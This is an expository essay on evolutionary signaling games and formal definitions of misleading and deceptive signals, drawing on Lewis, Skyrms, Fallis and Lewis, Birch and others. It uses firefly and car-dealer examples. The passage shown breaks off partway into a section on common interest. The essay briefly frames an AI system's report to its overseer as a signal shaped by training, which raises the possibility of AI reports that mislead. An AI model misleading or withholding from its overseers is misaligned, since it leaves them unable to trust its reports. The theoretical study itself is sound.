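# When misleading signals can persist: evolutionary signaling games and honest AI reports

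## Senders, receivers and signals: the basic model

Signaling games are mathematical models of communication between two parties, one of which has information the other wants. The informed party, the sender, observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, then chooses an act that affects both of them. Economists use these models to study hiring, and biologists use them to study begging and courtship. The simplest version comes from philosophy, where it was used to study how a sound or a mark could come to have meaning.

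Communication of this kind looks fragile, because the sender often has something to gain from a false message. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, describes a child who wants food whether or not it is in need, and a parent who wants to give up the food only if the need is real. Their interests conflict only when the child is not in need, because a false cry can then get it food. The parent therefore has some reason to ignore crying, and if parents ignore crying, no child has a reason to cry. Yet young animals do beg and their parents do respond, which needs an explanation.

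The philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* provides a baseline for what signals do when nobody has a reason to mislead.

### Lewis's game

Lewis was responding to W. V. Quine, who had attacked the idea that meanings rest on convention. Quine argued that people make conventions by agreeing on them, and that they cannot agree without already having a language. Lewis replied that a convention needs no agreement. It can be a pattern of behavior that solves a coordination problem and that nobody has a reason to depart from once it is in place. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, retell one of Lewis's examples, the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, and Paul Revere was to act accordingly. The opposite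 code would have worked just as well. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account is still arguably the received view of convention in philosophy.

The smallest version of the game has two states, each with probability ½. The sender sees which state holds and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver then chooses act 1 or act 2. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state (act 1 in state 1, act 2 in state 2) and 0 otherwise. Economists call the signals cheap talk because sending one does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver cannot check it. The sender and receiver have complete common interest because they rank the receiver's acts the same way in each state.

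A strategy is a full plan that covers every case a party might face. The sender has four:

- *straight*: A in state 1, B in state 2
- *crossed*: B in state 1, A in state 2
- always A
- always B

The receiver also has four strategies. A *straight* receiver does act 1 after signal A and act 2 after signal B, and a *crossed* receiver does the reverse. The other two ignore the signal, one always doing act 1 and the other always doing act 2. Each cell below gives the average payoff, which is the same for sender and receiver.

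| | Straight receiver | Crossed receiver | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight sender** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Crossed sender** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always A** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always B** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither party can improve on by changing its own strategy alone. Straight with straight and crossed with crossed are both equilibria, because a sender or receiver who alone switches strategy lowers their payoff from 1 to ½ or 0. Lewis called these two pairs signaling systems. They are the game's honest equilibria because the sender uses a different signal for each state, so the receiver learns the state. The meanings of A and B are conventional because the choice of which signal goes with which state is arbitrary.

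There are also pooling equilibria, in which the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver learns nothing. For example, if the sender always sends A and the receiver always does act 1, they earn ½. If only the sender changes strategy, the receiver still does act 1 and the payoff is still ½. If only the receiver changes, the payoff is also still ½, because a signal that is always A can't help the receiver match its act to the state. Neither player gains or loses by changing strategy alone, so this is a weak equilibrium. In a signaling system, a player who changes strategy alone does worse.

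### From reasoning to selection

Lewis explained how people settle on a signaling system by assuming that they are rational and that both the game and their rationality are common knowledge, meaning that each player knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on. When several systems would work equally well, the players choose the one that stands out. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, identifies two problems with this as an explanation of where meaning comes from. First, such common knowledge may itself require communication. Second, no system stands out in a symmetric game, and if one did, the players would already be treating some signal as meaningful, which is what Lewis's account needed to explain.

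In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms kept Lewis's game but removed the players' reasoning. Individuals simply have strategies, and strategies that pay better become more common through reproduction, imitation or trial and error. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) presents the resulting theory of meaning, which doesn't refer to what a sender intends or what a receiver thinks the sender intends, so it can apply even to bacteria. In a population that has settled on the straight system, senders use signal A in state 1 and receivers respond with act 1. Both habits persist because that pairing has succeeded in the past.

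Planer and Godfrey-Smith order the processes that can shape how senders and receivers behave from least to most thought required: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice. The same model fits an AI system's report to its overseer, the person or system that receives the report and decides what to do based on it. The AI system is the sender because it has access to something the overseer does not see, such as the steps it took in a task. Training that strengthens whichever reporting habits score well then plays the role that natural selection plays in Skyrms's version.

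The standard way to make "better strategies spread" exact is the replicator dynamics. Imagine one large population of senders and another of receivers, with individuals from each meeting at random. Let xᵢ be the share of senders who use strategy i and yⱼ the share of receivers who use strategy j. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)

Here uᵢ is the average payoff of sender strategy i against the current mix of receivers, and ū is the average over all senders; vⱼ and v̄ are the corresponding quantities for receivers. A strategy becomes more common when its payoff is above its own population's average and less common when it is below. The two equations depend on each other because each strategy's payoff depends on the current mix of strategies in the other population.

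Suppose that 40% of senders are straight, 20% are crossed, 20% are always A and 20% are always B, and that receivers split in the same proportions. A straight sender earns 1 when it meets a straight receiver (40% of the time), 0 when it meets a crossed receiver (20%), and ½ when it meets a receiver who ignores signals (40%), for an average of 0.6. A crossed sender averages 0.4, and the other two types average 0.5. The population average is 0.52. The straight share therefore changes at a rate of 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.032, the crossed share at 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.52) = −0.024, and each of the other two shares at 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.52) = −0.004. The four rates sum to zero because the shares always total 1.

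*Responsiveness and Robustness in the David Lewis Signaling Game* (Brusse and Bruner, 2017) uses a version that moves in whole generations, multiplying each strategy's share by its payoff and dividing by the average payoff. Under this rule, straight senders rise from 40% to 46.2% in one generation, and crossed senders fall from 20% to 15.4%. Receivers shift in the same way, which raises the payoff for straight senders, so a small initial lead keeps growing. After a second generation, straight senders are at 55.1% and crossed senders at 9.7%. If the crossed types had started with the lead, the population would have moved to the other signaling system.

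*Maynard Smith revisited* points out that the equations are limited because the modeler fixes the list of strategies at the start, so individuals cannot invent new ones.

### How much a signal reveals

Payoffs show how well the parties are doing, but they do not show how much the receiver could learn from a signal. Mutual information measures that, in bits. For each combination of state s and signal m, take the probability of the state once the signal has arrived, divide by its probability beforehand, and take the logarithm to base 2. The average over all combinations, weighted by how often each occurs, is the mutual information between state and signal:

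I = Σ P(s, m) · log₂ [ P(s | m) / P(s) ]

In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) trace the use of these log-ratios to describe a single signal's content to Skyrms. An entry is positive if the signal has made the corresponding state more likely and negative if it has made that state less likely.

Suppose two states are equally likely and the sender always sends A in state 1 and B in state 2. Signal A then raises the probability of state 1 from ½ to 1. The ratio of new to old probability is 2, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. The same holds for B and state 2, so the signal carries 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely states. If the sender instead sends the wrong signal one time in ten in either state, signal A raises the probability of state 1 to 0.9 and lowers that of state 2 to 0.1. The logarithms are 0.848 and −2.322, and their weighted average is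 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or about 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half the information. If the sender always sends A, the probabilities don't change, every ratio is 1, and the mutual information is 0.

When senders and receivers share interests, they can often correct this kind of noise. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) models three senders who observe the same state, each with an independent 10% chance of error, and a receiver who can count their signals. Following the majority cuts the error rate to 2.8%, so the majority signal carries about 0.82 bits of information about the state. In simulations, both the signaling and the majority rule nearly always evolved.

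A signal can carry a lot of information without benefiting anyone. When a straight sender is paired with a crossed receiver, the signal still carries a full bit about the state, but the receiver does the wrong thing every time and both parties earn 0. Shea and colleagues use cases like this to argue for a second notion of content, which depends on whether a signal's use helps maintain the sender's and receiver's habits. Mutual information measures the information available to the receiver, so it has to be read alongside the payoffs.

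### When signaling evolves and when it does not

Huttegger proved that in the two-state game with equally likely states, selection alone takes almost every starting population to one of the two signaling systems. The exceptions together take up zero volume in the space of possible starting points. One exception is a population with exactly as many straight as crossed types on both sides, which stays as it is until the slightest imbalance moves it towards one system or the other. The proof relies on common interest. Because both parties always receive the same payoff, the average payoff rises along every path, so the populations cannot cycle and must come to rest somewhere. All the resting points except the signaling systems are unstable.

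Learning gives the same result through an even simpler mechanism. In one model, a sender has an urn of colored balls for each state, and a receiver has one for each signal. Each draws a ball to decide what to do, and after a success each puts the ball back with another of the same color. Skyrms and three co-authors proved that this process reaches a signaling system with probability 1. *David Lewis in the lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which small groups of people playing the game quickly developed shared meanings for signals.

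When one state is more common than the other, a population can stay stuck without informative signals. Suppose state 1 occurs 90% of the time, an example from Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of *Signals*. A receiver who always does act 1 earns 0.9. Let all receivers behave this way, and let half the senders always send A and the other half always send B. A new straight sender does as well as the other senders, because every receiver ignores the signals. A new straight receiver responds to signals that are unrelated to the state, so it does each act half the time and earns only 0.5. If the states were equally likely, it would earn 0.5 like every other receiver, which is enough to survive until some informative senders appear, but at 90% it dies out before then.

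Huttegger proved that whenever the two states have unequal probabilities, a set of starting populations with nonzero volume evolves to pooling and stays there. This set is pooling's basin of attraction, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Simulations suggest that when one state is close to certain, the basin is nearly as large as those of the signaling systems. In the later chapter, Skyrms wrote "I was wrong" about his 1996 claim that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty".

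Pooling is most likely where it does the least harm. When one of the two states occurs 90% of the time, the sender and receiver lose an average payoff of only 0.1 per encounter by not communicating. Even a perfect signal would carry only 0.47 bits, because the receiver can already guess the state most of the time. High stakes can also make up for a state's rarity. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) makes explicit that a state's weight in the model is its probability multiplied by the value of responding to it correctly. If the rare state is the arrival of a predator and the right response to it is worth nine times as much, the two states have equal weight and signaling again evolves from almost all starting points.

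The pooling populations are also less secure than they look. Since receivers ignore the signals, selection does not act on the senders at all, and the mix of always-A and always-B senders can drift. If it drifts until everyone sends A, then B is vacant. A receiver who would respond to B with act 2 loses nothing by it, and a few straight senders can then exploit the opening. Steady mutation has a different effect, because it holds the mix near half and half. Hofbauer and Huttegger added a small rate of random mutation to the equations and found that the outcome turns on how often receivers mutate compared with senders. With equal rates, signaling evolves from almost every starting point as long as the likelier state has a probability below about 0.79. Above that, a population close to pooling attracts its neighbors. At 90%, receivers would have to mutate about 1.56 times as often as senders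 to remove the trap, and a ratio of 2 removes it at any probability. (Huttegger and colleagues later wrote that equal rates are always enough, but that holds only for a reduced game with some of the strategies left out.)

With three states, three signals and three acts, evolution can settle on an imperfect language even when the states are equally likely. The sender might use A for both state 1 and state 2, and use B and C interchangeably for state 3. The receiver then always gets state 3 right but has to guess between the other two, for a success rate of ⅔. The signal carries 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.58. Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, worked out which of these partly ambiguous languages can persist. A central condition is that no signal goes unused while some state is never communicated. A better language would need an unused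 signal to get started, and here there is none because B and C are both used for state 3. Skyrms reports simulations in which 4.7% of runs ended with a language of this kind. Mutation moves populations away from such languages more reliably in this game than in the two-state game with unequally likely states. A follow-up by Hofbauer and Huttegger, *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015), proves that with a little mutation, only the rest points close to full signaling systems are stable.

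Whether signaling evolves also depends on the receiver's alternatives. Brusse and Bruner gave the receiver a third act with the same payoff in every state, like a hedgehog that rolls into a ball whatever the threat. With equally likely states, some populations settle on this fallback once its payoff exceeds 0.5, the expected payoff from guessing, and the share that do so rises as that payoff increases. Brusse and Bruner also let the two populations evolve at different speeds, and signaling became more common when receivers evolved more slowly than senders. Senders then have time to adopt whichever system suits the existing mix of receivers, and the receivers follow. This result is in slight tension with the finding that more frequent mutation among receivers promotes signaling, but that finding concerns how often individuals try something new, not how fast selection changes a population.

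## What makes a signal misleading or deceptive

A wrong signal hurts both sender and receiver when they want the same thing, but when their interests diverge, the sender can gain from the receiver's error, which looks like deception. The traditional philosophical definition of deception is hard to apply to signaling games because it requires a deceiver who intends to cause a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, object that this excludes many animals that mislead others without intending to. The standard example is female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond.

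### Skyrms's definitions

Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* offers definitions that need neither beliefs nor intentions. They start from the content of a single signal m, which is a list with one entry per state:

⟨ log₂ [P(s₁ | m) / P(s₁)], log₂ [P(s₂ | m) / P(s₂)], … ⟩

These are the same log-ratios whose average is mutual information. Birch explains in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that the probabilities are frequencies in the population, so they don't depend on what any particular receiver thinks. A state that the signal rules out gets the entry −∞.

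A signal carries misinformation, in Skyrms's sense, if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. With two states, these conditions are equivalent. With three or more, a signal can raise the probabilities of the true state and a false state while lowering that of a third, and Skyrms's definition still counts this as misinformation.

Deception adds conditions about payoffs. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, set the definition out in three clauses:

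1. The signal carries misinformation.
2. Its use systematically benefits the sender, who gets more than if the receiver had known the true state and acted on it.
3. Its use systematically harms the receiver, who gets less than if it had known the true state.

Payoffs here play the role that intention plays in the traditional definition. A signal that benefits its sender tends to recur, so receivers are not misled by accident. Skyrms wrote that it matters little whether the third clause is included.

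### Scoring the fireflies

Suppose a male firefly is approaching a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 0.3, holds a predator with probability 0.1 and is empty with probability 0.6. Mates and predators always flash, and empty patches stay dark. A flash therefore has a probability of 0.4, and seeing one changes the male's probabilities to 0.75 for a mate, 0.25 for a predator and 0 for an empty patch. The content of the flash is ⟨1.32, 1.32, −∞⟩. Assume that approaching is still the male's best choice.

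When the sender is a predator, the flash raises the probability of the true state from 0.1 to 0.25. But it also raises the probability of a false state, the presence of a mate, from 0.3 to 0.75, so it carries misinformation by Skyrms's definition. The predator gets a meal it would have missed if the male had known the truth, and the male gets eaten. All three clauses therefore hold, and the flash is deceptive.

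A real mate's flash also carries misinformation, because it raises the probability of a predator from 0.1 to 0.25. Only the payoff clauses keep her from counting as a deceiver, because a male who knew the truth would have come to her anyway.

Fallis and Lewis think this shows that Skyrms's definition of misinformation is too broad. In their shell game example, a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other two cups rises from ⅓ to ½. One of those cups is also empty, so by Skyrms's definition you have been misled, although you have only ruled out a possibility. The definition also allows two misleading steps to add up to an improvement. Suppose the first of three states is true, and the probabilities move from (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and then to (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Each step raises the probability of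 a false state, but over the two steps together the probability of the true state rises and the probabilities of both false states fall.

Their alternative is to call a signal misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. There are several ways to measure accuracy. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true state. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each probability and its true value (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The spherical score divides the true state's probability by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, and higher is better. The table applies all three to a flash from a predator, first with the numbers above and then with rarer predators (mate 0.36, predator 0.04, nothing 0.6).

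| Score | Predators send 25% of flashes | Predators send 10% of flashes |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of the true state** (logarithmic) | 0.10 → 0.25, better | 0.04 → 0.10, better |
| **Brier** (lower is better) | 1.26 → 1.13, better | 1.41 → 1.62, worse |
| **Spherical** (higher is better) | 0.15 → 0.32, better | 0.06 → 0.11, better |

In the original case all three scores improve. Fallis and Lewis therefore accept that once males have adjusted to the presence of predators, the predator's flash is sneaky but neither misleading nor deceptive. They stay neutral about which score is right and say their argument doesn't depend on the choice, but the second column shows that the firefly verdict does. The scores agree in the shell game, where the cups start out equally likely. Among the fireflies, if 60% of patches are empty and predators send fewer than about 19% of the flashes, the Brier score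 gets worse because the flash puts so much probability on a mate. Fallis and Lewis argued in an earlier article that the Brier score is a poor measure, and a reader who agrees can keep their verdict.

### Misleading a receiver who has adjusted

This all assumes that the male's probabilities already account for the predators. In *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Zack M. Davis contrasts this male with one who meets the first mutant predator to copy the flash. Only mates had flashed until then, so he becomes certain that a mate is there and assigns zero probability to a predator when one is waiting. The flash is misleading by all three scores. After males adjust, it is no longer misleading by the logarithmic score, although the predators behave exactly as before. Davis asks whether a lie is still a lie once everyone has adjusted for it.

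Bayes' rule gives an exact answer for the logarithmic score:

P(s | m) / P(s) = P(m | s) / P(m)

A signal lowers the probability of the true state exactly when senders in that state use it less often than senders do on average. Predators that always flash can't mislead an adjusted male this way, but predators that flash only occasionally can. If 20% of them flash, a flash lowers the probability of a predator from 0.1 to about 0.06, and any rate below one third would also lower it. A signal can therefore mislead even receivers who know exactly how it is used. It can't mislead them on average, because the average change in the logarithmic score over all occasions is the mutual information between state and signal, which is never negative.

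Whether a signal is misleading also depends on how finely the states are divided. A commenter on Davis's post imagines a population that is 49% good and 51% evil. Everyone tells the truth except for a few evil people, 2% of the whole population, who lie. You ask a stranger whether they are good, and they say yes. The probability that they are evil falls from 51% to about 4%, so if they are an evil liar, they have misled you. But if "evil liar" counts as its own state, its probability has nearly doubled, from 2% to 3.9%, and the logarithmic score improves.

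Another comment gives a case that the logarithmic score seems to misclassify. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses name the right direction, and the rest name the opposite one. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness points south. The probability of north rises from ¼ to ⅓, so the logarithmic score improves, but the probability of south rises to ⅔ and the seeker walks directly away from the object. The other two scores worsen, which is the more natural result. The Brier score rises from 0.75 to 0.89, and the spherical score falls from 0.50 to 0.45. None of the scores accounts for payoffs, though, and a small error about the state that matters most can do more damage than a large error elsewhere.

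### Benefit, misuse and function

Disputes about deception concern the other clauses as well as accuracy, and Skyrms's main example helps explain them. The example has three equally likely states, and each cell gives the sender's payoff followed by the receiver's.

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1** | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| **State 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| **State 3** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

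In one equilibrium, the sender uses A in states 1 and 2 and B in state 3. After A, the receiver can't tell whether the state is 1 or 2, so it chooses act 3 for a certain payoff of 8 rather than guess between acts 1 and 2 for an average of 5. The sender gets 10, but would get only 2 if the receiver knew the state. By Skyrms's definition, A is deceptive. Skyrms used a modified version of this game, in which every signal is deceptive by his definition, to argue against Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible. Fallis and Lewis reply that these signals, like the empty cup, only rule out a false state, so nobody is misled.

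Fallis and Lewis also object to how Skyrms measures benefit. In their example, a sender gets 4 from a misleading signal and would get 0 if the receiver were informed, but could get 12 from an uninformative signal. The misleading signal satisfies clause 2, but its payoff is below the sender's average of 4.5 in that state. Selection is therefore removing the signal, and any use of it may well be accidental.

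The same baseline can exclude signals that selection favors. In another of their games, senders have only two signals for three states. At first, senders in state 1 use A, and senders in states 2 and 3 use B. A sender in state 2 gets 2 from B but would get 5 from A, so the false use of A spreads. By the time two sevenths of senders in state 2 have switched, A lowers the probability of state 2 from 1/3 to 2/9 and leads the receiver to the wrong act. A receiver who knew the state would have given the sender 10, so by Skyrms's test the sender has not benefited, even though switching to the misleading signal raised its payoff from 2 to 5.

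They also propose an example of deception at equilibrium. In the game in the table, the sender uses A seven ninths of the time and B two ninths of the time in state 1, reverses those proportions in state 2, and uses C in state 3. The receiver's best reply to both A and B is act 3. Sending A in state 2 lowers the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9, and the sender always gets its maximum of 10. This is a weaker example than the two-signal game. Since A and B lead to the same act, the sender would do just as well with a single signal for both states, so it gains from hiding which of the two states holds and not from lowering the probability of the true one.

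Some critics have dropped Skyrms's approach altogether. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in a 2011 review of *Signals* that Fallis and Lewis discuss, proposed that the deceptive uses of a signal are those that would undermine the signaling arrangement if they became more common. The predator's flash fits this definition well, because males would do better to stay away if there were enough predators. Fallis and Lewis test the proposal by raising the share of senders in a given state who use the signal. Predators already flash every time, so in their case the number of predators has to rise instead. Fallis and Lewis's counterexample is the two-signal game, in which act 1 remains a best reply to A however often senders in state 2 use it, so the false signal never destroys the receiver's trust.

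In Gregory McWhirter's 2016 account, a sender misuses a signal if its own pattern of use would make the true state more probable, and some false state less probable, than the average sender's pattern does. Misuse is deception if it also benefits the sender and harms the receiver. If receivers knew that a flash came from a predator, they would be certain a predator was present, whereas an average flash makes a predator only 25% likely, so the predator counts as a deceiver. McWhirter's account concerns members of a single population, so applying it to two species is a stretch. Fallis and Lewis object that when every sender follows the same misleading strategy, nobody departs from the average, so there is no misuse even though receivers are misled. The definition of misuse also covers senders who are more informative than average. A real mate misuses the flash, because her own pattern of use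 would make a mate certain, and again only the payoff conditions keep her from counting as a deceiver.

Artiga and Paternotte drop both payoff clauses, which require that the sender benefits and the receiver is harmed. They argue that white lies help the listener and sometimes harm the speaker, but are still lies. Fallis and Lewis drop the harm clause for a similar reason, but keep the benefit clause and let a benefit to the sender's genes satisfy it. Artiga and Paternotte imagine an animal that detects a predator its companions can't see and gives the alarm call for a different predator. The others flee in a way that isn't ideal but is better than staying, while the caller draws attention to itself. The call is false, harms the sender and helps the receivers. Artiga and Paternotte found no real case of this in nature, and rely on the comparison with human lies.

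On their own account, something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation or of keeping information from its target, and it does in fact misinform. A function is the effect that explains why the thing exists. An animal's trait usually gets its function from natural selection, while a human statement can get its function from the speaker's intention. The definition covers camouflage, which arguably involves no signal. It also separates deception from error better than McWhirter's account does. If a sudden mutation made part of a population misuse a signal, the result could meet McWhirter's conditions even though it would be closer to a collective mistake.

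The predator's flash passes the first half of this test because it spread by making males expect a mate. Whether it passes the second half depends on the definition of misinformation, which Artiga and Paternotte deliberately leave open. The flash is deceptive under Skyrms's definition but not under the logarithmic score, because an adjusted male is not misinformed by that measure. Artiga and Paternotte's account distinguishes deception from accident but doesn't settle the disagreement about accuracy.

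### When a fair arrangement contains deceptive signals

A different objection is that it makes little sense to judge signals one at a time. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, published in 2019, treats the sender and receiver as the two ends of a communication channel that they run together. The approach comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission. A distortion measure specifies how bad each act is in each state. Martínez derives one for each party from its payoffs:

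d = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff)

A distortion of 0 is the best possible result and 1 is the worst. In Skyrms's game payoffs run from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 8 is a distortion of 0.2. A code is the sender's and receiver's strategies taken together, which determine how often each act follows each state. Its rate is the mutual information between states and acts. For any pair of targets, D_S for the sender and D_R for the receiver, the rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that meets both:

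R(D_S, D_R) = min I(S; A), where average d_S ≤ D_S and average d_R ≤ D_R

The rate-distortion function depends only on the payoffs and the probabilities of the states, so it describes the problem the sender and receiver face before they choose strategies. In Lewis's game with three equally likely states, the two have identical distortions. They need 1.58 bits to eliminate distortion, and without communication the lowest distortion they can achieve is ⅔.

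In Skyrms's game, no code brings both the sender's and the receiver's distortion to zero. The best codes lie on a line between the sender's favorite and the receiver's favorite, and along that line neither can gain unless the other loses.

| Code | Sender's distortion (average payoff) | Receiver's distortion (average payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for sender** | 0 (10) | 0.133 (8.67) |
| **Halfway** | 0.267 (7.33) | 0.067 (9.33) |
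| **Best for receiver** | 0.533 (4.67) | 0 (10) |

The sender's favorite equilibrium is the one described above, in which the sender uses A in states 1 and 2. In the receiver's favorite, which is also an equilibrium, the sender uses A in state 1 and B in states 2 and 3, and the receiver answers A with act 1 and B with act 2. Both codes transmit information at a rate of 0.92 bits, but the sender's favorite separates state 3 from the others, whereas the receiver wants to separate state 1.

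The halfway code is a perfectly even compromise, but it contains a deceptive signal. In state 1, act 1 follows 30% of the time and act 3 follows 70% of the time. In state 2, act 2 follows 70% of the time and act 3 follows 30% of the time. In state 3, act 2 always follows. The sender can run this code by choosing among three signals with these frequencies, with the receiver doing the act that has the same number as the signal. Martínez considers signal 3, which the sender uses 70% of the time in state 1 and 30% of the time in state 2. When state 2 holds, the signal lowers that state's probability from 0.33 to 0.30. The sender gets 10 instead of the 2 it would get from an informed receiver, and the receiver gets 8 instead of 10. All three of Skyrms's clauses therefore hold. The signal still counts as deceptive under Fallis and Lewis's correction, because the logarithmic, Brier and spherical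 scores all get worse.

Martínez denies that deception in Skyrms's sense amounts to manipulation, but doesn't reject the definition itself. Receivers have power over senders too, since they can withhold the acts senders want. If the sender is manipulating the receiver at the sender's favorite equilibrium, then the receiver is manipulating the sender at the other one.

Martínez acknowledges that the halfway code is not an equilibrium. The sender would gain by always using signal 3 in state 1, so something besides the two parties' incentives has to maintain the compromise. The same payoffs are possible without misleading anyone if the sender reports the exact state and the receiver chooses act 3 in 70% of cases in state 1 and in 30% of cases in state 2. Whether an arrangement is fair is therefore a separate question from whether its signals are honest. This supports Martínez's complaint about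 the word "manipulation" but does not undermine the definitions of misleading signals.

Davis replied to Martínez in *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021) with the example of a health agency that advises the public against buying face masks during a shortage, so that doctors can have them. The advice may be the best available if it is judged purely as a code linking states to acts. Davis accepts that the mathematics alone gives no reason to call it a lie, but still wants to distinguish signals that help people understand their situation from signals that serve to control what they do. A commenter adds that signals can usually be used for control only because most senders use the same signals to help people understand their situation.

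### Whether a signal can be false

To be a lie, a signal must have content that can be false, as well as an effect on probabilities. Skyrms defines a signal's content as the list of states the signal doesn't rule out, joined by "or". The content of the flash is then "mate or predator", which is true whichever of them sends it. Birch shows that no signal can be false on this definition, because the content excludes a state only if senders never use the signal in that state, and a false signal would have to be used in a state its content excludes. A looser rule could ignore states whose probability falls below, say, 1%, but Birch rejects this because a signal could then carry each of two pieces of information without carrying both together.

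To solve this, Birch defines a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest honest equilibrium. If the game has honest equilibria, the nearest is the one closest to the population's current mix of strategies. If it has none, the nearest is the one that the smallest change in the game's payoffs would create. Birch applies this to a begging game in which needy young always signal and healthy young sometimes do. At the nearest honest equilibrium only needy young would signal, so the signal means "I am needy" and is false when it comes from a healthy one.

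For the fireflies, the natural candidate for an honest equilibrium is one in which only mates flash, which would make the predator's flash false. But Birch defines an honest equilibrium as one with a different signal for every state, and the fireflies have three states (mate, predator, nothing) and two signals (flash, dark). Applying the definition requires either merging "predator" with "nothing" or imagining a new signal for predators. Birch raises the general difficulty but offers no solution. Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah, which is an error if leopards and cheetahs are separate states but correct if "large cat" is one state.

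Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive a signal's meaning from how sender and receiver use it in the contexts of the actual game where they have common interest. Between a *Photinus* female and male, the flash means that a mate is ready. When the predator sends the same flash outside that context, the flash is false. "Wolf" likewise keeps its meaning even if boys who cry wolf for fun come to outnumber the people who have seen one.

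The two proposals can assign different meanings to the same signal. Take the imperfect language from the previous section, in which the sender uses A for states 1 and 2 and uses both B and C for state 3. If B is a little less common than C, then B stands for state 2 in the nearest honest equilibrium. On Birch's account, B therefore means state 2, although no sender has ever used it for that state. On Skyrms and Barrett's account, B means state 3, which is more plausible. However, their account can't determine what a signal means when there are no contexts of common interest. It is also inadequate on its own when receivers have become wary even of honest senders, and Skyrms and Barrett suggest using Birch's idea in that case.

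Shea and colleagues' definition of functional content gives the same result for the fireflies. It includes a state in a signal's content only if both sender and receiver do better in that state than they would without signaling. Predators and mates both gain when a male answers the flash, but the male gains only when he finds a mate, so the flash's content is just "mate". The predator's flash is therefore false at equilibrium by all three methods. It may still not mislead a male who has adjusted to it, because a signal's falsity depends on the honest use behind it, while whether it misleads depends on how the receiver currently interprets it.

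Skyrms and Barrett also simulated how false signals could grow out of honest ones. A sender and receiver with common interests first learned an alarm signal through the urn method described earlier. The sender then acquired an extra module that could override the usual signal when no predator was near and there was food to steal. The sender typically learned to give the alarm at those moments, with a success rate of about 90%, while the receiver still responded correctly in nearly all other encounters. In these simulations, a quarter of encounters offered a chance to lie. When such chances were much more common, lying eventually destroyed the signals' meaning.

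### Lying, misleading, withholding and vagueness

The models let us distinguish four things that people often confuse. Suppose a dealer is selling a car that has been in a crash.

*Lying* is saying something false, such as "This car has never been in an accident" about a car that has. In a signaling game, this corresponds to sending a signal in a state that its content excludes, so defining a lie requires one of the accounts of content above. Human lying normally also requires that the speaker believe the statement is false, a condition the games leave out. A lie need not mislead, since a buyer who knows that every dealer says this about every car learns nothing from it.

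Whether a signal is *misleading* depends on its effect, so a true statement can mislead. A dealer may truthfully say "It passed its inspection last month" about a car that has been in a crash. If dealers say this less often about crashed cars than about others, it makes a crash seem less likely.

*Withholding* leaves the buyer less informed than the dealer could have made them. The sender who uses A for both state 1 and state 2 is withholding, but the receiver's probabilities still become more accurate. Fallis and Lewis treat this as keeping someone in the dark, which they distinguish from deception, while Artiga and Paternotte count it as a possible function of deceptive behavior. Withholding can mislead when silence is itself a signal. Many birds and mammals call when they find food, and where most finders call, one that stays quiet makes the presence of food seem less likely.

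*Vagueness* is using a signal that covers several states, as when the dealer says that the car is "in reasonable condition". It can be mathematically identical to withholding, where one signal also covers several states. A sender is withholding if they have a more exact signal and avoid it, as senders with a known bias often have reason to do. A sender with only two signals for three states has to be vague about some of them.

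## How much shared interest informative signals need

Signals can mislead even when sender and receiver mostly agree. A common view adds that once the two disagree enough, signals stop informing anyone at all. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, tested this view, which rests on a simple argument:

1. When interests conflict, the sender does better by lying.
2. When lies are common, the receiver does better by not listening.
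3. When nobody listens, the sender has no reason to send anything informative.

Enough conflict of interest between sender and receiver should end communication, unless something such as a penalty for lying keeps senders honest. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a version of this breakdown in which the sender falls silent instead of lying, and compare it to the US police warning that anything you say can be used against you.

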